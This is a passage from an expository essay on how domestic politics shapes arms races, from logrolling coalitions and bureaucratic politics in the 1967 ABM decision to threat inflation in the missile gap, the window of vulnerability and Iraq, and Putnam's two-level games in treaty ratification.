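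A single group may still be too weak to get its way, but groups can logroll by supporting each other's projects. Suppose an army, a navy and a group of steelmakers each want a project that is worth 10 to them and costs the country 30, and each group pays a tenth of the nation's costs. If only one project goes ahead, its backers gain 7, but the other two groups lose 3 each and will oppose it. If all three go ahead, at a total cost of 90, each group gets 10 and pays 9, so all of them support the package. Everyone else pays the remaining 63 and gets nothing.

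The example leaves out the reaction abroad, which did more harm in Snyder's main case, Germany before 1914. Landowners wanted tariffs on grain, which hurt Russian exporters. The navy and heavy industry wanted a battle fleet, which alarmed Britain. The army planned for a rapid offensive, which threatened France and Russia. In Snyder's account, none of these groups set out to make enemies of all three powers, but their combined programme had that effect.

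A coalition like this has to justify its programme to the public. Snyder called the justifications strategic myths. One is that a small loss abroad will set off a chain of others. Others are that the attacker has the advantage, or that a rival is a mortal danger and yet will back down if threatened. Some of these beliefs also make a security dilemma severe. Jervis treated the belief that the attacker has the advantage as a cause of rivalry, while Snyder asked who gained from spreading it.

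Snyder expected the problem to be worst in "cartelized" states, where a few compact groups share power, and he counted Imperial Germany and Japan before the Second World War among them. Voters in a democracy can punish leaders for the costs, and a unified leadership such as the Soviet Politburo also has reason to consider the total, but neither system is immune. He explained American policy in the early Cold War partly as a bargain between politicians who prioritized Europe and others who prioritized Asia, which produced a commitment to contain communism in both.

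Fareed Zakaria, in *Realism and Domestic Politics* (1992), objected that Snyder assumed the international system rewards moderation, so that any immoderate policy seems to need a domestic cause. Germany, for example, had hostile powers on both sides, so even a unified German state might have wanted an army that frightened its neighbours. The fleet is harder to explain by external threats, because it added Britain to Germany's likely enemies and was of little help against France or Russia. Snyder's theory is therefore more convincing about the fleet than about the army.

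Snyder also thought that leaders can come to believe their own propaganda. This is plausible, but it makes his theory harder to tell apart from the security dilemma. Private papers full of sincere fear would normally count as evidence for the security dilemma, but Snyder would also expect to find them a generation after the myths took hold. Historians would have to trace the fear to its origin and see whether the groups that benefited from it were promoting it before others believed it.

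### How agencies shape decisions

Government agencies have interests of their own, even when no contractor is involved. Graham Allison's *Essence of Decision* (1971), a study of the Cuban missile crisis, became the standard account of how those interests affect foreign policy. Allison began with the usual assumption that a state acts like one rational person, then set out two alternatives.

In Graham Allison's organizational-process model, a government is a collection of large organizations that divide up the work and follow standard procedures, because nobody could run a ministry by treating every problem as new. Leaders can therefore choose only from what these organizations already know how to do, and the result is often something no leader intended. In 1962, Soviet crews in Cuba laid out missile sites in the same pattern they used at home and did little to camouflage them, so American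 analysts could recognize the sites from the air. An analyst who assumed a single rational planner might have wondered whether Moscow wanted the Americans to find them.

In Allison's governmental-politics model, policy results from bargaining among senior officials, who see different sides of a problem and want different things, partly because of the jobs they hold. An agency in this model wants a larger budget, high morale and control over its own work. An arms programme can provide all three, so the agency has a reason to favour the programme regardless of its view of the enemy.

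In *Are Bureaucracies Important?*, Stephen Krasner (1972) argued that this view understated presidents' responsibility, since the president chooses the heads of the agencies, decides whose advice to hear and can dismiss anyone who disagrees too much. Allison's own case, the Cuban missile crisis, included examples that fit his argument poorly. McNamara, who ran the Defense Department, was much less eager to use force than the military. Two of the most important advisers, Robert Kennedy and Theodore Sorensen, were loyal to the president and had no agency to defend. When missiles based in Cuba shot down an American reconnaissance plane, President Kennedy vetoed his advisers' decision to bomb a missile base in return.

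Krasner also argued that routines cannot explain sudden change, such as President Nixon's opening to China. He also worried about the implications for democracy, since voters have no reason to remove a president who was never in control. But he accepted that agencies can decide policy when a president is not paying attention. This exception covers much of an arms race, which lasts decades and involves thousands of decisions about designs, tests and budgets that no president sees. Krasner's objection is strongest for crises and for the few weapons that become public controversies.

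In *Rethinking Allison's Models*, Bendor and Hammond (1992) examined the logic of the models and concluded that they needed substantial reformulation. They argued that simple routines can add up to sophisticated behaviour, much as a chess program follows fixed rules and still plays well, so an organization that works by routine need not be rigid or foolish. They thought the governmental-politics model contained too many factors to yield clear predictions, and that it neglected hierarchy by treating the president too much like one bargainer among several. Without clear predictions, analysts can describe almost any decision afterwards as the result of bargaining. A good test therefore needs a case in which officials' private positions are on record and the final policy is hard to explain except by bargaining.

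### The 1967 decision to deploy missile defence

On 18 September 1967, McNamara gave a speech in San Francisco about anti-ballistic missiles (ABMs), which are meant to shoot down incoming warheads. He said a heavy ABM system would lead the Soviet Union to build more offensive missiles, leaving both sides no safer after spending billions. He then announced that the United States would deploy a lighter system against China. He ended by warning of the "mad momentum" behind new nuclear weapons and that the government would face pressure to expand the system.

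Morton Halperin, who had worked on the issue in the Pentagon, made the US decision to deploy an anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system the central puzzle of his work on bureaucratic politics. In *The ABM Puzzle* (Brookings, 2006), the opening chapter of his book on the subject, he asks why McNamara announced the deployment in a speech that argued against missile defence. He also asks why the Joint Chiefs of Staff and senior senators called the system a first step towards a defence against the Soviet Union, and why the initial construction looked just like the start of one. A government with a single purpose should not have produced these contradictions.

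The armed services had been competing over missile defence for a decade. *Advice and Dissent* recounts that in November 1957, less than two months after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, newspapers reported an Army proposal to turn its anti-aircraft missiles into an ABM system for $6.7 billion. The next day they reported that the Air Force had sent the Joint Chiefs a paper in which it doubted that the Army's system would work. A few days later the Air Force announced that it was developing its own system.

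By the mid-1960s the Joint Chiefs were united in favour of deploying an anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system. They may have agreed to back one another's programmes, since McNamara was also refusing a new bomber, a new long-range missile and a larger force of existing missiles, and a divided military would have been easier to refuse. According to the State Department's Office of the Historian, one of the Chiefs' favourite arguments was that the Soviet Union already seemed to have an ABM system. American intelligence could not at first tell whether a Soviet system called Tallinn was meant to stop aircraft, missiles or both, and the Chiefs cited it as proof of hostile intent. Better information later showed that Tallinn was weak and posed no major threat to the American ability to retaliate.

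The Tallinn case complicates the realist claim that interests prevail only when a threat is credible. The threat was credible partly because the Chiefs, an interested party, chose the alarming reading of ambiguous evidence. They may have believed that reading, and caution about an unknown system is reasonable. But the case shows that an agency can help make the threat that justifies its programme credible, at least until better intelligence arrives.

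McNamara tried to stop the deployment of anti-ballistic missiles. In January 1967, past and present presidential science advisers and Pentagon research directors met President Lyndon Johnson at the White House's invitation to discuss it. The Joint Chiefs wanted to defend 25 population centres. A White House record of the meeting, *POTUS ABM Mtg JAN 1967*, shows that James Killian, who had been Eisenhower's science adviser, doubted the need for even a limited system and thought going any further would be "extremely dangerous". Johnson compromised by including about $375 million for production in that month's budget but putting off deployment while he sought arms talks with Moscow.

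The talks did not start, and the pressure continued. In *Hidden Agendas and Missile Defenses*, Michael Krepon (2009), who studied under Halperin, summarizes Halperin's explanation of the September decision. In this account, the ABM was becoming a symbol of military preparedness, and both the Joint Chiefs and defence-minded members of Congress wanted it. McNamara opposed it but would not break with the president over it. A light system against China gave the supporters a deployment and let Johnson and McNamara say they were not starting a race with the Soviet Union.

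Military need is a poor explanation for the system. Government officials widely agreed that it could not fully protect the country from an all-out Soviet attack and that a Chinese attack would be suicidal. A unified state might still have bought the system as some insurance against reckless leaders in Beijing or as a bargaining chip in talks with Moscow, but it would have had no reason to describe the system in contradictory ways.

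Industry had less influence on the US decision to deploy an anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system than Eisenhower's warning might suggest. Halperin (1972), in *The Decision to Deploy the ABM*, judged that contractors could only supply arguments to supporters in the administration and help arouse concern in Congress. The main contractor, AT&T, depended less on military work than most large contractors. It wanted the job mainly because its role in national defence helped it resist an antitrust suit that would have split off its laboratories and its manufacturing arm. Halperin wrote as an insider, which has both advantages and risks, and he acknowledged that some of what he wrote about officials' positions was guesswork.

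Johnson's part in the decision can also be read as support for Krasner's view that presidents remain in charge. The Office of the Historian notes that he approved McNamara's speech in advance. *Rationalizing ABM in the 1960s* tested the national interest, bureaucratic politics, the military-industrial complex and domestic politics as explanations, and concluded that each president chose the justification that met his own political needs. Time's *The ABM* repeated a joke of the period that the system was a defence against American Republicans. On this reading, the Joint Chiefs mattered mainly because a public quarrel with them would have hurt Johnson politically.

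In March 1969 the new president, Richard Nixon, changed the system's purpose from protecting cities against China to protecting American missiles against a Soviet first strike, but kept much the same interceptors and radars. This fits the domestic-structure explanation, which predicts that a weapon will survive a change in its official purpose. But in 1972 Washington and Moscow agreed by treaty to limit missile defences to two sites each, and the United States later abandoned its system. The private benefit from missile defence was large enough to produce a deployment in 1967 but did not prevent later restraint.

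### Innovation from below and from above

In *Innovation and the Arms Race* (1988), Matthew Evangelista asked where new weapons come from. He compared how the United States and the Soviet Union developed tactical nuclear weapons, which are small enough to use on a battlefield, and found that the process ran in opposite directions in the two countries.

In the United States, new weapons usually began with scientists in a weapons laboratory, or officers working with them, who saw that something had become technically possible. They won over colleagues and then promoted the idea to senior officers and Congress, often by finding a military need for it. An outside event, such as the Korean War, might then create an opportunity, and the country's leaders approved the weapon last. The foreign threat helped its promoters win support but was not the source of the idea.

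In the Soviet Union, secrecy and central control discouraged this kind of initiative. Engineers did preparatory work, but a major new weapon usually had to wait until the leadership decided to respond to a development abroad. The leadership could then direct money and people to the project very quickly. The Soviet defence industry had its own interest in continued production but less freedom to begin something new.

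If Evangelista is right, American weapons innovation came largely from inside the country and Soviet innovation was largely a response to it, so each of the two main explanations of arms programmes fits one side better. American officials could then mistake a Soviet response to their own weapons for an independent threat and use it to justify the next weapon.

His evidence comes mainly from one type of weapon, and missile defence does not fit the pattern neatly. The Soviet Union was deploying a system around Moscow in the mid-1960s, before the United States had deployed one. The American Army had been working on missile defence since the 1950s, so the Soviet leadership may have been responding to American research. It may also have simply wanted to defend its capital.

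Arms control inspectors normally look for finished weapons, factories or test sites. In Evangelista's account, by the time an American weapon reached that stage, it already had supporters in the laboratories, the services and Congress. Restraint would have been easiest at the beginning, when only a few scientists wanted the weapon, but foreign inspectors would have had almost nothing to see then.

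## Electoral incentives and the exaggeration of threats

Armed services and laboratories can promote a weapon, but politicians have to fund it, and in a democracy they also have to win votes. Snyder expected elections to limit the strategic myths that expansionist coalitions spread. But a politician usually loses less by exaggerating a foreign danger than by playing down one that turns out to be real.

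### Why alarm pays

Suppose a politician thinks there is a probability *q* that a rival state's new weapon is a serious danger. The politician would lose 9 points of public standing by playing down a danger that proves serious, and 1 point by raising a false alarm. Raising the alarm is the better choice if 9*q* is greater than 1 − *q*, which is true whenever *q* is above 10 percent.

Some alarm at low probabilities makes sense for the country too, since being unprepared can be much worse than wasting money. But a false alarm harms the country more than it harms the politician, because taxpayers buy the weapons and the rival may respond to them. If a false alarm does 3 units of harm to the country and being unprepared does 9, the country should arm only when *q* exceeds 25 percent. Between 10 and 25 percent, the politician gains from an alarm that the country would be better off without. The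 explanation in that range is domestic by Fearon's test, because a unified state would not have raised the alarm.

Intelligence officers can also exaggerate threats, even though they don't seek votes. Raymond Garthoff, in *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, a history of the CIA's work on the subject, writes that analysts often hedged towards the most plausible worst case. They believed that an underestimate could bring disaster, while an overestimate would only lead to unnecessary military preparations. They almost never considered that Soviet programmes might partly be reactions to American ones, in which case a false alarm could increase the danger by prompting further American preparations.

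Party competition adds to the incentive. A challenger can accuse the government of weakness without paying for the alternative, and the government can protect itself by sounding tougher. An opposition politician who thinks the danger is exaggerated has much less to gain by saying so, because if the sceptic is right, nothing happens and few voters notice. Interest groups are unlikely to correct the imbalance, because Snyder's point about concentrated benefits and scattered costs applies here too. *Alarums and Excursions*, from the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that the growth of American power has made the problem worse.

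Governments also control most of the evidence, so a president who wants to alarm the public can release the frightening reports and keep the others secret. Calming the public can be harder, because a president may be unable to publish the proof without exposing how spies or aircraft obtained it.

### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested its first intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. American officials and politicians began to warn of a "missile gap" in Moscow's favour. The forecasts below come from Garthoff and from the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*.

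| Forecast | Soviet ICBMs expected | Soviet ICBMs deployed |
|---|---|---|
| US intelligence agencies jointly, December 1957 | 100 by mid-1959, up to 500 by mid-1961 | None in mid-1959, four in 1961 |
| CIA, early 1960 | 36 by the end of 1960, 100 by mid-1961 | Two at the end of 1960, four in 1961 |
| US intelligence agencies jointly, August 1960 | Up to 700 by mid-1963 | About 200 |
| US Air Force, December 1960 | Up to 950 by mid-1964 | About 200 |

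The United States had its first operational ICBM in September 1959 and never had fewer than the Soviet Union during the supposed missile gap. Senator John F. Kennedy nevertheless made the gap an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign. That October he said on television that the Soviet Union would be ahead in "those very decisive weapons of war" in the early 1960s. The Arms Control Association notes that intelligence officials had given Kennedy estimates they later revised downwards, so the inaccurate numbers were not mainly his fault. But he chose the Air Force's numbers over what Eisenhower's officials told him.

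In public debate, politicians also compared the number of missiles that the United States planned to build with forecasts of how many the Soviet Union could build if it tried. It was January 1960 before the defence secretary, Thomas Gates, began giving Congress an estimate of what Moscow probably would do. An internal paper, the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968), blames the crisis on this comparison and the shock of Soviet successes in space, and maintains that the agency's estimates contributed to the crisis but did not cause it. The CIA had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the paper is right that the agency's analysts neither published their estimates nor made the comparison.

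President Eisenhower understood the military balance better than most of his critics, partly because American U-2 aircraft had been photographing the Soviet Union since 1956. Because the flights were secret, he could not use the photographs to answer Kennedy's party in public. This secrecy helped the challenger, who could cite an alarming forecast while the government withheld its best reasons for doubting it.

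### The window of vulnerability

In the 1970s the Soviet Union began putting several separately aimed warheads on each of its large land-based missiles. American critics of arms control warned of a "window of vulnerability" that would open in the early 1980s and last until new American missiles arrived, during which a Soviet first strike could destroy most of the American land-based missiles in their silos. According to one common calculation, Moscow would need to fire only 210 of its 1,400 ICBMs to destroy about 90 percent of the American missiles. Ronald Reagan took up the warning in his 1980 presidential campaign.

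The idea owed much to Team B, a panel of outside experts that the government set up in 1976 to independently assess the intelligence on Soviet forces. Podvig (2008), in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, describes how the panel disputed both the CIA's view of Soviet intentions and its figures for missile accuracy. Later official estimates moved towards Team B's position on both, and stated that the Soviet Union aimed to be able to "fight, survive, and win a nuclear war."

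Accuracy mattered because a missile silo is a small, strong target. Analysts measure accuracy by the radius of the circle around the target in which half the warheads would land. If a warhead must land within 300 metres to destroy a silo, and half land within 250 metres, two warheads aimed at the same silo have about an 86 percent chance of destroying it, assuming that both work and that their errors are independent. If half land only within 375 metres, the chance falls to 59 percent. If 1,000 silos were attacked this way, about 140 would survive in the first case and about 410 in the second.

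Podvig compared the American estimates with records kept by Vitalii Kataev, a Soviet official who advised the Communist Party leadership on the defence industry. When the Soviet Union tested improved versions of its missiles in 1977, American analysts mistook them for a new generation that they had not expected until the 1980s, and estimated their accuracy at about 220–280 metres. Soviet planners used their own flight tests to estimate it at 350–400 metres. The tests also covered a shorter distance than a real attack would have, so accuracy in wartime might have been worse. The Soviet Union did develop missiles accurate to 220 metres, but it decided to build them only in 1983 and deployed them only in 1988. Podvig calculated that Soviet forces barely reached the feared capability in 1991, a decade after American intelligence reported that they had it.

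Team B was responsible for only part of this error. Before the panel met, American intelligence estimated the accuracy of the first Soviet missiles with separately aimed warheads at about 470 metres, and afterwards it generally used about 400. The figure in Kataev's records is 650–700 metres, so the analysts whom Team B considered complacent had already overestimated the missiles' accuracy. Podvig thinks Team B's revision mattered mainly in combination with the misreading of the 1977 tests.

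Moscow would probably have gained little from the window of vulnerability even if it had been real, because American submarines and bombers alone could have destroyed more than 70 percent of the Soviet Union's economic value. Those who believed in the window replied that a president left with only those weapons would not dare use them, because the Soviet Union could still destroy American cities with its remaining missiles. The alarm therefore depended on a prediction about how a president would respond, as well as on the figures for missile accuracy.

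The role of elections is less certain here than in 1960. They explain why the window of vulnerability became a national issue better than they explain why experts believed in it. Team B's members were not candidates for office, and many had feared Soviet intentions for years. They and the official analysts also had to explain why the Soviet Union kept adding warheads after it had reached rough equality. In their 1977 estimate, the official analysts took this as a sign of ambition. Podvig attributes the build-up mainly to the inertia of the Soviet military industry, which Americans at the time could not easily see.

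### Iraq in 2003

Before the United States invaded Iraq in March 2003, George W. Bush's administration claimed that Saddam Hussein had chemical and biological weapons, would soon have nuclear ones and was working with al-Qaeda. Almost none of this was true. Kaufmann (2004), in *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas*, asked why public debate had not exposed the weak claims, when the theory of a democratic "marketplace of ideas" predicts that it would.

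Part of Kaufmann's answer is that the administration changed the question from whether the United States could contain Iraq as a regional power to whether Saddam might attack Americans at home. Most experts and politicians had agreed that containment could work, and arguing against that consensus directly would have been difficult. People who had favoured containment disagreed about the new question, and some of them now supported war. Kaufmann compares this to how the Republicans came to power in 1860. They had long been in the minority on economic policy, so they made slavery the main issue and split the Democrats.

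The administration also controlled the intelligence. In October 2002, shortly before Congress voted on the war, it released part of an official estimate but kept forty caveats and dissents secret. More than 130 members of Congress attended hearings on Iraq between July and October, and none questioned the claims about Saddam's intentions or his nuclear programme. Kaufmann adds that the president had more authority with the public than any critic, that the press and the opposition were weak, and that the attacks of 11 September 2001 had left people frightened. Democrats hoping to run for president preferred to criticize Bush for not being tough enough.

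Scholars disagree about which of these causes mattered most. *Militarized Patriotism* (2007) disputes that presidential power or fear after September 11 explains the failure. In *Selling the Market Short* (2005), Krebs and Kaufmann disagree about what the marketplace of ideas did. *American Foreign Policy and the Politics of Fear* (2009), a collection edited by Trevor Thrall and Jane Cramer, tests realism, domestic politics, psychology and constructivism against one another as explanations of threat inflation.

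Voters did eventually punish Bush somewhat. Approval of his handling of the war fell from 71 percent in March 2003 to between 41 and 46 percent a year later. Kaufmann attributes the fall to American casualties and continuing resistance in Iraq rather than to the exaggerated claims about weapons, because most Americans still believed those claims. If he is right, politicians risk less by exaggerating threats in an arms race than before a war, because an unnecessary missile causes no casualties and so voters may never find out that it was unnecessary.

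### The case for honest error

Many of these mistakes could have happened without any political motive. Soviet secrecy left large gaps in the evidence, which American analysts often filled by assuming that Moscow would do what Washington would have done. According to The Strategy Bridge's *National Styles, Strategic Empathy, and Cold War Nuclear Strategy* (2022), predictions that the Soviet Union would build 500 missiles a year were extrapolated from the capacity of the American economy. Soviet leaders, with a much weaker economy, decided that about 200 ICBMs would be enough to deter an attack in the early 1960s. Khrushchev added to the confusion by boasting that his factories turned out missiles "like sausages." He told his son that the number of missiles mattered less than whether Americans believed in Soviet power.

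A similar defence can be made for Iraq. The Carnegie Endowment (2004) argued that fixing the system was more useful than "obsessing on 'who lied,'" since the world's leading intelligence services had all misjudged Iraq, and parliaments and the press had failed to question them. Foreign intelligence services had no stake in American elections, so their mistakes are good evidence that some of the error was honest. Those mistakes do not explain why the administration withheld the forty caveats and dissents.

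Honest errors should also include both overestimates and underestimates, and American errors did. Garthoff reports that in the 1950s analysts underestimated the number of Soviet soldiers and medium bombers, and overestimated the number of submarines and aircraft carriers. None of these errors became a public issue. The missile gap and an earlier "bomber gap" did, and both made the Soviet Union look stronger than it was. In the case of the bomber gap, analysts had projected 700 to 800 heavy bombers, but the Soviet Union never had more than 150, plus about 50 used as tankers. Politicians may not have caused the errors, but they had reasons to publicize those that exaggerated the Soviet threat.

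The 1960s are the hardest period for the electoral explanation to account for. In 1974 the American strategist Albert Wohlstetter compared past forecasts with later Soviet deployments and showed that those made in the 1960s had often been too low. The CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development, 1960-72* reaches the same conclusion, and finds that the forecasts underestimated missile launchers by about as many as the previous decade's had overestimated them. For example, the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–4–63*, of March 1963, reported no evidence that Moscow was trying even to match the number of American weapons. From 1967 to 1969 the Soviet Union began installing more than 250 missile silos a year, and by 1972 it had about 1,600 finished or under construction.

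American politicians faced elections throughout the 1960s, so electoral incentives cannot easily explain why forecasts that had been too high became too low. The CIA's explanation is that analysts did not realize how much the Soviet leadership was willing to sacrifice to catch up. This mistake about Soviet priorities had no obvious benefit for any American politician.

But secret forecasts are a poor guide to what politicians tell voters. Analysts had been underestimating the number of Soviet missiles for years when Melvin Laird, the incoming defence secretary, said in January 1969 that there was "no question" that Moscow was seeking the ability to strike first. His evidence was a missile that released three warheads in tests. As the SALT II arms treaty neared completion, a former special assistant to Eisenhower pointed out in The New York Review of Books that the missile could not aim the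 three warheads separately. He added that Laird and Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, had pressed the CIA to raise its estimate of the threat.

The same writer rejected Wohlstetter's broader claim that the United States consistently underestimated Soviet strength. He conceded that the forecasts of the late 1960s were too low but argued that the Soviet threat had rarely exceeded the analysts' worst case. Both men could be right about the numbers, since a Soviet force can exceed the most likely forecast and still fall short of the worst one. They disagreed partly about which forecast drove policy. Wohlstetter's critic thought that officials habitually treated the worst case as the probable one.

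Wohlstetter's criticism also helped bring about the Team B exercise. Underestimates in the 1960s thus contributed to overestimates in the late 1970s, as one would expect if people were overcorrecting for earlier mistakes.

### Telling inflation from error

Kaufmann proposed four signs that distinguish threat inflation from ordinary caution. Officials may make claims that disinterested experts would find implausible. They may assume the worst about many largely unrelated questions, or demand less proof for alarming reports than for reassuring ones. They may also argue in a circle, as when the Bush administration treated Saddam's hostility as evidence that he had weapons and the weapons as evidence of his hostility.

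These signs are useful when the evidence is public. When it is secret, outsiders can more easily check the timing of the alarm, who gained from it and how people reacted to corrections.

Sincere alarm about a threat should follow new evidence. Fear of a missile gap did, since it began with the Soviet tests of 1957, three years before the presidential election. But by the time Kennedy was campaigning on the issue, the CIA had cut its forecast of Soviet missiles for 1960 from 100 to 36. Condoleezza Rice, who became Bush's national security adviser, had written in 2000 that Iraq could not use weapons of mass destruction without facing "national obliteration." Bush administration officials had wanted to remove Saddam since early 2001, but they began their public campaign in the summer of 2002. The September 11 attacks may have made them less willing to accept risks in the meantime, but the attacks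 did not give Iraq any new weapons.

Almost any estimate benefits someone, so the fact that an alarm was convenient is weak evidence of bias. The evidence is stronger when several agencies have the same information and each reaches the conclusion that suits it. In 1958–59 the Soviet Union stopped testing ICBMs for a long time. The Air Force, which would receive much of the money for American missiles, concluded that the Soviet missile worked and was already entering service. The Army, Navy and CIA correctly concluded that it had problems. This lower estimate also suited the Army and Navy, which competed with the Air Force for funds, though that rivalry may have helped them reach the right conclusion.

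British estimates from the same period show that interests were not the only reason for disagreement. Working from raw intelligence very similar to the Americans', British analysts judged the Soviet ICBM programme more accurately but did rather poorly on Soviet medium-range missiles. The difference came from the assumptions each country's analysts made.

How people react to corrections is probably the best of these tests, because it does not require guessing what they believed at the start. When satellite photographs in 1961 showed only a handful of Soviet ICBMs, intelligence officials abandoned the claim that there was a missile gap. According to the Office of the Historian, they later revised a forecast because the Soviet Union had interrupted its missile deployment in 1962, probably for technical reasons. Kennedy's administration had already begun to retreat from the claim soon after taking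 office, although by then he no longer needed it to win an election.

The window of vulnerability ended less cleanly, because the American weapons programme outlasted the reason for it. In 1983 a presidential commission led by Brent Scowcroft concluded that a disarming Soviet attack was virtually impossible. Yet it recommended putting the new MX missile in the existing silos, whose supposed vulnerability had been a main argument for new missiles. In 1985 American intelligence revised its accuracy figure for one of the main Soviet missiles from about 220 to about 390 metres, close to the Soviet figure. By then the American build-up was well under way.

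Some officials refused to accept the correction on Iraq. In January 2004, the same week that American inspectors reported finding no evidence of the weapons, Vice President Dick Cheney said there was "conclusive evidence" of Iraqi weapons programmes. In polls between February and April, 57 percent of Americans still believed that Iraq had possessed weapons of mass destruction before the war. Iraq is therefore the clearest of the three cases of threat inflation, while the missile gap looks more like an honest error that a challenger exploited.

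### Why leaders neglect shared dangers

Politicians who exaggerate a rival's strength may do very little about a danger that threatens both countries. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026) builds on Sears's work to explain how states adopted nuclear weapons and why they have kept them. When the atomic bomb was new, people disagreed about whether it endangered humanity. Leading scientists and many politicians called for international control of atomic energy or even world government, but President Harry Truman was only half persuaded, and Stalin seems never to have considered it. By the time the danger was widely recognized, governments had built their security arrangements around the bomb, and giving it up would have been hard.

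The article's second argument is about timing. Many people believe that nuclear weapons make major war less frequent but far more destructive if it comes. The present generation gets the benefit immediately, while much of the expected harm falls on other countries and on people not yet born. Keeping the weapons may therefore be a good gamble for those alive now even if it is a terrible one for humanity as a whole. The next generation will face the same choice and may make the same gamble.

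*Nuclear war as a predictable surprise* (Rendall, 2022) makes a similar argument and suggests that the annual risk of nuclear war is closer to one in a hundred than one in a million. At 1 percent a year, the chance of a nuclear war is about 4 percent over a four-year term, but about 39 percent over fifty years. The politician in the earlier example needed a 10 percent chance of being caught out before raising the alarm, so 4 percent would not be enough. The country should act when the risk is above 25 percent, a level the cumulative risk would reach in 29 years.

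The conclusion depends heavily on the annual risk. At one in a thousand, the country's cumulative risk would not reach 25 percent for nearly three centuries, and people might find a way to make nuclear weapons obsolete before then. Rendall accepts that this could happen if the risk were low enough, but given the record of the Cold War, he doubts that we have that much time.

Americans neglect the threat of nuclear war despite being aware of it. In surveys from 2018, they put their chance of being affected by a nuclear attack in their lifetimes at close to 50 percent. Yet in mid-2022, a few months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, they named inflation as the country's most serious problem. Researchers in the 1980s asked people why they had not named nuclear war as the most important problem. The most common answer was that nuclear war was a distant worry, while unemployment, inflation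 and budget cuts were problems now. Others felt they could do nothing about it.

American politicians talked constantly about a Soviet first strike even though it was also unlikely, so the rarity of nuclear war cannot be the whole explanation. The difference may be that warning about a rival wins votes before anything happens, as the missile gap did for Kennedy in November 1960. He could also offer voters the simple remedy of building more missiles. A leader who warns of a danger shared with the rival usually has to propose restraint by both sides, which an opponent can call weakness. The incentive to exaggerate the threat from a rival therefore makes the shared danger harder to address.

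This kind of neglect does not require elections. Stalin did not have to win any, and Rendall finds no sign that Vladimir Putin prioritizes solving the problem of nuclear weapons. Rendall's main exception is Mikhail Gorbachev, who made dramatic offers to the West partly because he deeply feared nuclear war. Gorbachev did not have to defend his offers in a competitive national election, but earlier Soviet leaders did not face such elections either, and they made no comparable offers. Short terms of office can make neglect worse, but a leader who expects to rule for decades can still leave the consequences to later generations.

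The 2026 article predicts the same pattern with some other technologies. If governments sprayed sulphates into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet, they would have less reason to cut emissions, and temperatures could rise sharply if a war or pandemic later stopped the spraying. The article applies the argument more tentatively to AI. The danger would pass if developers could make advanced AI safe once and for all, but if they have to keep it safe indefinitely, the risk in any one year might look small enough to leave to the next government.

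## Ratification at home as a barrier to treaties

A leader who reaches an agreement with a rival may still fail to get it approved at home. In the United States, a treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the senators present, so 34 senators can block it when all 100 are present.

Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, described national leaders as playing a two-level game at two tables. Foreign governments sit at one, and legislators, agencies, interest groups and the leader's own party sit at the other. Putnam used "ratification" to mean any domestic process that an agreement must survive, whether or not it involves a vote. In 1930, for example, the Japanese military had a special role in approving a naval treaty. Dictators therefore face ratification too, though they usually have more freedom than elected leaders.

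### Win-sets

Imagine two governments bargaining over a percentage cut in their arsenals. The first would accept any cut from 20 to 70 percent, and the second any cut from 35 to 90 percent. What they can agree on depends on the first government's legislature:

| Cuts the first legislature will accept | Possible treaties | Result if they split the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 20–70 percent | 35–70 percent | 52.5 percent |
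| 20–40 percent | 35–40 percent | 37.5 percent |
| 20–30 percent | None | No treaty |

In the last row, both governments would accept any cut between 35 and 70 percent and may trust each other completely. There is still no treaty, because the two countries' win-sets do not overlap.

The middle row shows why a government may welcome a difficult legislature. If the first government prefers small cuts, its legislature's ceiling of 40 percent moves the bargain 15 points in its favor. The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out that negotiators often gain power from being visibly unable to make concessions. While negotiating the Panama Canal treaty in the 1970s, the US secretary of state repeatedly warned the Panamanians that at least 67 senators would have to accept the result. Schelling also warned that a negotiator who uses this tactic can end up committed to terms the other side cannot accept,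 as in the last row.

Because domestic constraints are useful in bargaining, negotiators have a reason to exaggerate how tightly their legislatures bind them, and their counterparts have a reason to doubt it. Putnam notes that if both sides knew exactly what would pass, nobody would submit a treaty that was bound to fail. Suppose the second government can propose only one treaty and knows only that the largest cut the legislature would accept is equally likely to be anywhere between 30 and 50 percent. If it values each point above its own minimum of 35 equally, its best proposal is a cut of 42.5 percent. That treaty has only a 37.5 percent chance of passing, although there is a 75 percent chance that the legislature would have accepted a cut of at least 35 percent. Half of the achievable treaties therefore fail in this example because the second government, though acting reasonably, proposed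 a larger cut than the legislature would accept.

Putnam called a failure of this kind involuntary defection, meaning that a government cannot keep its promise because people at home refuse to approve it. In voluntary defection, a government breaks its word because it gains by doing so, which is the fear behind the security dilemma. Both kinds can discourage a partner equally. In the earlier payoff example, a government would hold back only if it saw at least a two-thirds chance that the other side would too. Even if it trusts the other government completely, it will race if it sees only a 60 percent chance that the other legislature will agree.

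Arms treaties take effect only after both sides have ratified, so a failed vote usually means losing the treaty, not leaving one country unarmed. The risk is greater when one side acts first. At a summit in Bonn in 1978, West Germany and Japan promised to stimulate their economies, and President Jimmy Carter promised to lift controls on American oil prices. West Germany and Japan enacted their parts more than six months before Carter acted on his, though he did keep the promise. Putnam found that the concern at Bonn was mainly whether leaders could deliver, with little worry about deliberate cheating.

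The Bonn summit also shows that domestic politics can help an agreement. In each country, a minority inside the government already wanted the policy that foreigners were demanding, and used that pressure to defeat its opponents. Putnam gives a case in which division at home widens a win-set. If 45 percent of voters like only treaty A, 45 percent like only treaty B, and the other 10 percent prefer either to nothing, each treaty would win 55 percent of the vote. If 90 percent instead like only A, treaty B cannot pass. Under the Senate's two-thirds rule, however, neither treaty would pass in the divided country.

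Arms control rarely benefits from this kind of division. Few people at home complain that a treaty cuts the enemy's arsenal too deeply, so they mostly differ in how willing they are to go without one. A negotiator can then try to win votes with side payments, which are benefits offered in exchange for support. Putnam advises offering them to undecided legislators, since firm supporters would vote for the treaty anyway. The Carter administration, for instance, used public works projects to win over wavering senators on the Panama Canal treaties.

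### Why hawkish presidents pay less

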